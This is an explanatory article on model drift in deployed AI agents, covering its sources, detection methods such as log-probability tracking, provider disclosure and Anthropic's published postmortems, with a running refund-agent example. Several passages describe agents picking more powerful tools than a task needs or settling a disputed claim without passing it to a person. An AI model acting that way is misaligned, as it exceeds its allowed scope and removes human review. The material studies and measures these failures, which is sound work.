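# How Model Drift Becomes Wrong Actions in AI Agents

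## What is model drift, and how does an agent differ from a question-answering tool?

Model drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI system behaves on the same kind of task. The systems discussed here run on large language models, which generate text one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies now build these models into help desks, coding tools and back-office software. Such a product can pass every test before launch and behave differently three months later, either because somebody changed the model or because something around it changed.

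How much drift matters depends on what happens to the model's output. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer-service system whether she can return a pair of boots. A question-answering tool replies with text explaining the shop's refund rule, and a person reads it before anything happens. An agent looks up her order and issues the refund. In an agent, the model chooses an action, software executes it, and the result returns to the model for its next choice.

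### The agent loop

The customer writes that the boots don't fit and that she wants her money back. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction with a tool name and arguments. In this case, the tool is "find the order" and the argument is her customer number. Software runs the lookup and adds the record (boots, $120, delivered twelve days ago) to the model's input, alongside her message. The model responds with a second tool call to refund $120 for this order. The model writes to the customer only after the payment system moves the money and returns a confirmation. A step is one model decision with its tool call, and a run is the whole sequence for one task.

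Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, put the same thing in symbols. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ, which contains every message so far, and generates a response Gₖ, which may include tool calls. The environment then sends back a result Rₖ. With ⊕ for "joined end to end", a run of K steps is

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

The question-answering version of the shop's system stops at G₁. If G₁ is wrong, the customer has a wrong sentence on her screen, and she can doubt it or ask someone else. In the agent, G₂ is a payment. Every result also feeds the next decision, so a mistaken order record at R₁ is still in the context when the model fills in the refund amount. (The notation assumes that the software keeps the complete history. Some agents shorten or summarize theirs to save space.)

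The software around the model, called the harness, consists of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the shop's developers wrote), the settings, the context management, the tool definitions and the permission rules. The harness also determines how much the agent differs from the question-answering tool. If the shop requires an employee to approve each refund first, the system is still an agent, but a person reads the model's output before anything happens, as with the question-answering tool.

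### What drift is not

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. Part of this variation is deliberate, since the software normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Output can still vary at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced most of this remaining variation to changes in server load. Computers round off as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the load affects the batch size, which can change the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get different answers on a busy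 afternoon and at night, even if nothing has been updated in between.

This run-to-run variation adds up in agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One configuration scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0. So if a refund agent handles 95 of 100 test cases correctly on Monday and 92 on Thursday, the drop alone doesn't establish that the agent has drifted.

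A constant error rate isn't drift either. If the agent has refunded the wrong item in 2 cases out of 100 since launch day, that is a defect, possibly a serious one. Drift begins when the rate rises to 5 in 100 and stays there. A planned upgrade is also not drift in itself, because the shop chose it, knows its date and can test it first. But if the new model approves more late returns than the old one, and nobody intended that change and no test covered it, the change is drift.

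The words "same kind of task" in the definition also matter, because a change in the test can look like drift. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a paper on when models carry out tool calls, lists an execution rate of 100% for GPT-5.4 in July and 0% on August 19. The two measurements used different scripts and prompt wording, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the passage of time.

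In older machine learning, model drift had a narrower meaning. Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024) define it in the IBM explainer *What is model drift?* as a loss of performance due to changes in the data or in the relationship between inputs and outputs. Data drift means that the inputs change, as when the shop starts selling furniture and customers write about sofas. Concept drift means that the right answer to the same input changes. For example, if the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, it should now refuse a request on day 20 that it would once have approved. In both cases the model itself stays the same. A language model that another company hosts can also change even when the inputs and right answers do not, so the wider definition is necessary.

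The usage of "drift" hasn't settled. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the field's common terminology as nascent and list detecting drift among the barriers practitioners face. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for the spread between repeated runs of an unchanged model, random variation that the definition used here excludes.

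### Where drift comes from

Drift has five sources: the model's weights, the serving software and hardware, the harness, the inputs and tools, and stored memory or context.

The weights are the numbers that training produced, often billions of them. A provider changes them by training the model further or by serving another model under the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of examples), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and further reinforcement learning among the changes made to deployed models. The usual protection is a pinned version, a named snapshot that the provider says will stay the same. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the shop's own instructions, tools or records.

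The same weights can also produce different outputs when the software or hardware running them changes. A program reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, the address at which the provider serves it. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint can stay up and fast while the software, routing or hardware behind it changes. They hosted models themselves and changed one thing at a time. Swapping the serving software shifted the outputs detectably by the next hourly check, as did quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In December 2025 their monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a commercial provider, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. These results show that the outputs changed, but not whether the answers got worse.

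Operators often change the harness themselves. For example, someone at the shop adds "be generous with loyal customers" to the system prompt, and refunds go up. But in a finished consumer product, the provider controls the harness, and users may never learn of a change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a probable case with xAI's Grok 4. In October 2025, Grok's website gave a pseudo-scientific claim scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, every score was between 70 and 75. Over the same two weeks, the average through xAI's API stayed at 24.8. The likely cause is a change in the website's instructions rather than in the model, but this is an inference because xAI published no documentation.

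Inputs and tools include everything that reaches the model from outside. Data drift and concept drift belong here, even though in pure concept drift the system behaves as before but becomes wrong. Holdsworth and colleagues add upstream changes, such as a data feed that switches from dollars to euros. In a question-answering tool, such a change might put a wrong figure in a paragraph. For the refund agent, the order lookup could start including shipping in the total, so that the same model with the same instructions pays out too much.

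Some agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of these notes by giving each model the same scenarios with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, five trials each. Biased memories degraded the tool calls of every model in the study, even when they made up only a small fraction of the memories the agent retrieved. Neutral memories had little effect. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower process, in which stored knowledge departs from the facts as an agent summarizes its own summaries and loses a little each time. In the shop, "asked once about an exchange" might turn into "prefers exchanges", and eventually the agent might never offer the customer her money back. The paper illustrates this process but doesn't measure it, so it doesn't establish how fast it happens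 in practice.

An agent usually has more of these sources than a question-answering tool does, because it has tools and often memory. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on the same difficulty, which is that both the agent and its environment can change.

### Steps and slopes

New weights, serving software and system prompts are sudden changes, because somebody installs them at a particular moment. Most tool changes are sudden too. Customers' questions tend to shift gradually, except after something like a product recall, and memory builds up entry by entry.

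An early record of ChatGPT shows the step pattern clearly. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day, with 207 days of data from March to early October 2023. The model name was not pinned to one version; according to OpenAI's documentation, it would follow the latest. They scored the answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. The average score stayed at about 0.296 from March 24 to June 27. It dropped on June 28 and stayed at an average of 0.246 until the records end.

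To check that this wasn't chance, they computed z-scores, which divide the gap between two averages by the variation expected from chance alone. A z-score above 2.58 or below −2.58 is significant at the 99% level. The z-score for the June change was −142. When they split the flat stretch before it in half and compared the halves, the z-score was −1.0. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, so the jump shows that the model changed but is only weak evidence about whether users were worse off.

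An operator may still see a slope where there was really a step. Providers can move traffic to a new version a little at a time, and they can run several versions behind one name. If a share s of the requests goes to the new version, then

observed rate = s × (rate of the new version) + (1 − s) × (rate of the old version)

and the observed rate climbs with s even though neither version ever changes. The gap between versions can be large. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* compares two backends that served GPT-4.1 under a single endpoint name, told apart by an identifying code in the responses. With the same system prompt and prompt type, the model executed the tool call in 16 of 74 trials on one backend (22%) and in 1 of 126 on the other (under 1%).

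If a provider moved its traffic from the low backend to the high one over four weeks, a quarter at a time, the operator's chart would show 6%, 11%, 16% and then 22%. Someone reading the chart would probably look for a gradual cause, such as a change in what customers ask, and would not find one.

If the mixture keeps changing, the endpoint may always look erratic and show no trend. Leshin and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to tell a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable".

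### The ChatGPT study of 2023

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to drift in language models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The best-known result was that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

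Random variation can't explain all of the change. On a set of opinion-survey questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, while 2.8% differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found a problem with the study that had led many readers to conclude that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. In the study's first version, all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. When they ran the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither was really doing the arithmetic. In one typical response, the March version listed the divisors to check, checked none of them, and declared the number prime. On this reading,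 GPT-4's default guess had changed from "prime" to "composite", and its score collapsed because the test contained only primes.

The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that included composites, and this account explains them only in part. On an even mix of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, close to the 51% in June. But a model that nearly always answered "prime" should also have scored about 50% in March, not 84%. The choice of composites may explain some of the gap, since Narayanan and Kapoor had kept only hard ones by removing every number with a factor below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attributed part of the drop to the June version being less responsive to instructions to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that change but thought their objection still held.

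Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour has outlasted the argument about primes. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with the prompt it actually gets. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can change behaviour a great deal without changing capability. In a talk that October, they said they had found no evidence of lost capability, but that behaviour had changed on certain prompts. That seems right given the 2023 evidence.

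In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which display well in a chat window but stop the code from running. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March, so the code itself had improved. A person could easily have deleted the marks, but software that passed the output on unchanged would have failed nine times out of ten.

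The study also included an early agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. This time the older version of GPT-4, from March, broke the required format, and the agent's answers matched the reference only 1.2% of the time, compared with 37.8% in June. In one case the March model found the correct answer, that two politicians were both Democrats, but the agent returned an error message because its software could not parse the reply.

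## How often do deployed models change, and how soon does anyone notice?

The ChatGPT study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it couldn't show how often a model changes while its name stays the same. Measuring that requires sending the same queries to the same endpoint for months, which gets expensive with ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

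One change test, which repeats a small fixed query over time, costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year. It detects whether an endpoint's outputs have changed, but not whether the change does any harm.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 60% becomes −0.51 and 55% becomes −0.60. Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them, along with the text. Log probabilities reveal a fall in the probability of "Hello" from 60% to 55% almost at once, whereas someone who sees only the text would need over a thousand answers to be reasonably sure of it.

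Almost, because log probabilities also wobble from one request to the next, for the reasons of server load and rounding described earlier. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send the same short prompt N times and ask for one token of output each time. They use the single letter "x", since longer prompts hardly improved detection.
2. Average each token's log probability over the N responses. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value in that list, because the true value can't be higher.
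3. Repeat this for a second window of N responses, taken later.
4. For each token, take the gap between its two averages, ignoring the sign. Then average the gaps over all the tokens.

With aᵢ for token i's average in the first window, bᵢ for its average in the second, and n tokens in total, the result is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −2.6 in the first window and −0.7, −1.1 and −2.8 in the second. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so S is 0.3.

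A permutation test then checks whether an S of 0.3 is larger than chance would produce. It pools all 2N responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the window a response came from doesn't matter, so random splits should often give an S as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of random splits that reach 0.3. If only 4 out of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.004 and the endpoint has probably changed.

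Chauvin and colleagues tested how small a change log-probability tracking can catch by altering five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in 290 known ways, from a single step of fine-tuning to deleting weights. They scored it and two other methods by how often each ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a 100-question algebra test 0.878, and an older statistical method called Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra test, and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

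All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little. In one model, a LoRA step changed them about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary fine-tuning step.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. Their monitoring totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a one-in-five chance of changing within any three months.

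| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
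| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

To count changes in the field study, Chauvin and colleagues compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly responses. They flagged a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. They didn't use the permutation test because, with 189 endpoints tested every hour, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 45 false alarms a day. Their thresholds miss the small changes that the method caught in the laboratory, so the true rate of changes of any size is probably higher than 0.86.

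But nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But the rates also differed: providers that mainly host open-weight models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year, compared with about 0.27 for Azure, xAI and OpenAI together. This may surprise anyone who chose an open-weight model for its stability, but a company can change how it serves a model even when the published weights stay the same.

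The study flagged no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate, there would have been about six, so these endpoints were clearly steadier than the rest. But the result is also consistent with a true rate as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (the usual 95% limit, 3 divided by the observation time). It is also weak evidence of how stable OpenAI's models are when other companies serve them. The study flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure in the second half of 2025, but none in a pinned GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's own API.

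The method also can't test every endpoint or catch every change. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also shorten answers at busy times without changing the first token. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there, though its own API still allowed them.

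Some of the changes may not matter to users. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. An online shop whose refund agent ran on that endpoint would have received an alarm and perhaps found nothing wrong with its refunds.

### Tests that need only the text

Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a 2026 paper with several of the same authors, introduces a method for these endpoints, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking).

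At temperature 0, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token nearly every time, even after a small change to the model. If "Yes" has a probability of 80% and "No" has 10%, a shift of one percentage point still leaves "Yes" more likely. A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Tiny rounding differences then decide between them, so the endpoint returns one token on some requests and the other on the rest. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time. Mathematically, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change grows without limit on a tied prompt and falls to zero on an untied one.

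To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Every later check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference by taking half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies. If an input's answers used to be split evenly between two tokens and are now all the same token, the distance is 0.5.

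With only three samples per prompt, an unbroken tie gives the same token all three times in one case out of four (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so a single prompt would often raise false alarms. The monitor therefore averages over the five prompts and counts a change only if the distance stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. A rule this cautious adds days to the detection delay, the time between the start of drift and its discovery.

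A search of 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, found at least one border input on 78% of them. The monitoring ran once a day for 23 days on 53 endpoints from an earlier list and found 8 changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate from log probabilities, but the two rates are hard to compare because this one comes from only 3.3 endpoint-years of observation and a different threshold. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

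One of the eight changes is publicly documented. The hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion parameters on January 29, 2026, according to its changelog. Software that kept using the old name then got its responses from a different model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used the older method, Model Equality Testing, to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve them as Meta released them. They collected about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts from an endpoint, and the same number from Meta's published weights. They then compared completions in pairs and counted how often both had the same character in the same position. If completions from the same source match more often than completions from different sources, the endpoint is not serving the model as Meta released it.

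In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints failed tests that compared them with a reference. Perplexity failed every test, and on one measure its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which the paper discloses Liang co-founded, passed every test. These results don't show that the endpoints changed over time, since an endpoint may have differed from the reference from the day it opened.

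Another approach is to compare writing style. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tells models apart by features such as word frequency and emotional tone. But it used 2,000 generated fictional reviews per OpenAI model, along with news stories and tweets, which is a lot of text to pay for every hour.

### What providers disclose

Customers need change tests because providers don't announce every change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model providers and seven hosting companies on their public documentation. All nine providers offer dated or versioned model names, and eight keep a changelog. The changelogs record launches and prices well, but only a minority of providers document changes in an existing model's behaviour, and two flag the behaviour changes that matter for safety.

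None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. The model name returned with a response is only the provider's claim. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that the files are identical. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind it.

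The model behind an unpinned name can change much more often than 0.86 times a year. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. Customers could read about these changes in the release notes, but their software kept calling the same name.

Some evidence suggests that models also change behind names that should be more stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the same experiment on the pinned snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. The experiment measured how strongly agents' preferences followed those of the model judging them. The score averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes the change to a silent update by OpenAI. That is possible, but a fault in the experimenters'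 own software might also produce exact zeros in every run, for example if it stopped reading the model's replies correctly.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) makes a longer and more careful comparison. The experiment simulates a venture fund in which a model reads a startup's pitch and its founder's profile, then decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stays the same while the founder's gender, origin and university vary. Facchini ran it in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with 248,400 requests in all. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models in the first round and withdrawn another from the route the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium it gave them had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

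A fund using the fourth model would have received no sign of the change. Two measurements a year apart can't show when it happened, or whether it happened all at once.

Changes to consumer chatbots are even harder to track. Seven of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored run both an API and a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares chatbots' scores for the same presidential actions on different days. For Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus, scores given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Most of that difference was present after one day, and only 0.06 to 0.14 points developed later. Mistral's difference reached 1.0 because the system behind the chatbot had changed. The chatbots could also search the web, so news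 may explain some of the change after the first day.

### Anthropic's server bugs of 2025

These studies provide little evidence about detection delay because providers almost never confirm when a change took place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two postmortems with dates. Both are the company's own accounts and cover problems that enough users complained about. They leave out changes that nobody noticed, so the typical delay could be longer or shorter than in these cases.

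| What changed | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers (Sonnet 4) | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers (Sonnet 4) | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty token selection (Haiku 3.5) | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Caching bug in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
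| Instruction to write less in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The day counts cover the time from the start of a problem to its fix, including the time engineers spent finding the cause, so the detection delay was shorter.

The first three come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On August 5, the company's routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it didn't reach every platform until September 18.

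Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual mix of good and bad feedback. It didn't start investigating until late August, about three weeks after the bug appeared. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the engineers didn't connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

A test suite could miss this because the overall failure rate might barely change. If the failure rate were 10 percentage points higher on the wrong servers than on the right ones, then with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by 0.08 points, or by 1.6 points in the worst hour. Both increases are smaller than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of unchanged agents. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final result would miss them. Its privacy rules also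 kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

The bug was much worse for some users than the averages suggest. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

An outside change test would probably have missed the early weeks as well. An hourly query would have reached a wrong server about once in five days, and one odd response among 24 barely moves an average. Such tests are good at catching changes that affect every request and poor at catching those that affect a few. (Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the log-probability study, so there is no comparable rate for Claude.)

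The second bug was easier to see. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English question might get an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

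The third had a longer history. Parts of the calculation that picks the next token ran at different numerical precision, so they sometimes disagreed about which token was the most probable, and that token could drop out altogether. Anthropic had put in a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed that it had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. (The postmortem dates this to both August 25 and August 26.)

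But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They found the bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. They did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user complaints that fitted the same bug.

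All three problems overlapped, on different models and different hardware. To anyone reading the complaints, it looked like random and inconsistent degradation.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again that Claude had gotten worse. This time the model and the API were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the harness that Claude Code shares with two related products. If Anthropic is right about the API, a change test run on the API would not have detected the problem.

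The first change was a deliberate one to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to "medium" and explained the change in a message inside the product.

Anthropic's internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which the company judged a good trade. Users disagreed and soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the decision. Claude Code had displayed a message about the change, but a business that ran it automatically and unwatched could easily have missed the message.

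The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls remain available at each step. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour so they would resume faster. The software should have done this once per session, but after a session had been idle once, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn.

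The agent kept working with less and less record of why it was acting. Users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Their usage limits probably ran out faster too, because the missing text prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input.

This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions resumed after being left idle for an hour, a condition that short automated tests would rarely reproduce. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

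The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, which it was about to release, tended to write a lot. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing, and it released the instruction with the new model on April 16.

By then Anthropic was already investigating the earlier complaints. As part of that work, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation, which the earlier tests hadn't included, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers took the instruction out on April 20.

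As in 2025, the overlap made the cause harder to find. The first two changes were both active from March 26 to April 7. None of the three was active between April 10 and April 16, when the third began. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using internal test versions of Claude Code, and the company now wants more of them to use the same version as its customers. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

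## How does a small change in a model become a wrong action?

When the caching bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning, users saw what Anthropic calls "odd tool choices". A change like that leads to wrong actions by altering the agent's individual decisions, so it helps to follow one decision from start to finish.

### From scores to a payment

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 31, and the shop's refund window is 30 days. The request, the order record and the shop's rules are in the model's context. The model scores every possible next token, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities. The finished output might be a polite refusal or a tool call that refunds $120 to the customer's card.

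Up to this point, everything is text. The harness then looks for a tool call in it. It may compare the call with the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and the kind of value each one needs. It also applies the shop's permission rules. If the call passes, the payment goes through. A call can pass even when a refund is the wrong decision, because these checks only test whether the call has the right form and follows the written rules.

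Drift can enter at six points:

| Decision | What the shop intends | What the agent does after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Refuse a return on day 31 | Refunds it |
| Which tool | Exchange boots that are too small | Issues a refund |
| Which arguments | Refund the $120 boots | Refunds the whole $165 order |
| In what order | Wait until the boots arrive, then refund | Refunds first |
| When to stop | Refund once, then write to the customer | Refunds again when the confirmation is slow |
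| When to ask a person | Pass a disputed $900 claim to an employee | Settles the claim itself |

Instructions strongly affect whether an agent acts. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compares old and revised versions of Skills, which are files of instructions that coding agents load for particular jobs. With the revised version, the rate at which four agents took a required action rose by an average of 23 percentage points. These revisions were deliberate improvements, and part of the gain may come from replacing outdated instructions. But a careless edit could presumably raise the rate of an unwanted action just as much.

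The choice of tool depends partly on how the harness describes the tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests whether models pick a more powerful tool than a task needs. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description cut premature use of powerful tools by 16.0 points in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already rarely made the mistake (1.5%) and showed no measurable change. DeepSeek's model was less quick to choose a powerful tool, which would look like an improvement in a test of only its first choice, but the rate at which it eventually used one rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

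Models have difficulty putting steps in the right order even without drift. In *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with many tools, most failed calls went to a tool whose inputs didn't exist yet. For example, a model would search for locations, then skip the first stage of narrowing them down and go straight to the second, although its prompt gave the correct sequence. These calls did no harm because they failed, but a payment service with no connection to the warehouse would make the payment even if the model called it too early.

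### When a small shift flips the action

Text can express degrees of confidence. If a question-answering tool becomes slightly more lenient, its answer might change from "you probably don't qualify" to "you may still qualify", and the customer can ask the shop which it is. An agent with a 53% probability of approving the refund doesn't send 53% of the money. It sends $120 or nothing. (Some arguments do allow degrees, since an agent can also refund $110.)

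The temperature setting determines how a small shift in the scores affects the choice. Suppose the model has only two options, with score a for approving and score b for refusing. At temperature T, the probability of approving is

P = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a/T), and writing g for the gap a − b, gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

If g is zero, the options are tied and P is 50% at every temperature. Otherwise, a low temperature magnifies the gap. Suppose that at T = 1 the agent approves 48% of requests like this one, and after an update it approves 53%. The gap has moved from −0.08 to +0.12. The same two gaps give very different results at lower temperatures:

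| Temperature | Approval before the update | Approval after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 99.9994% |

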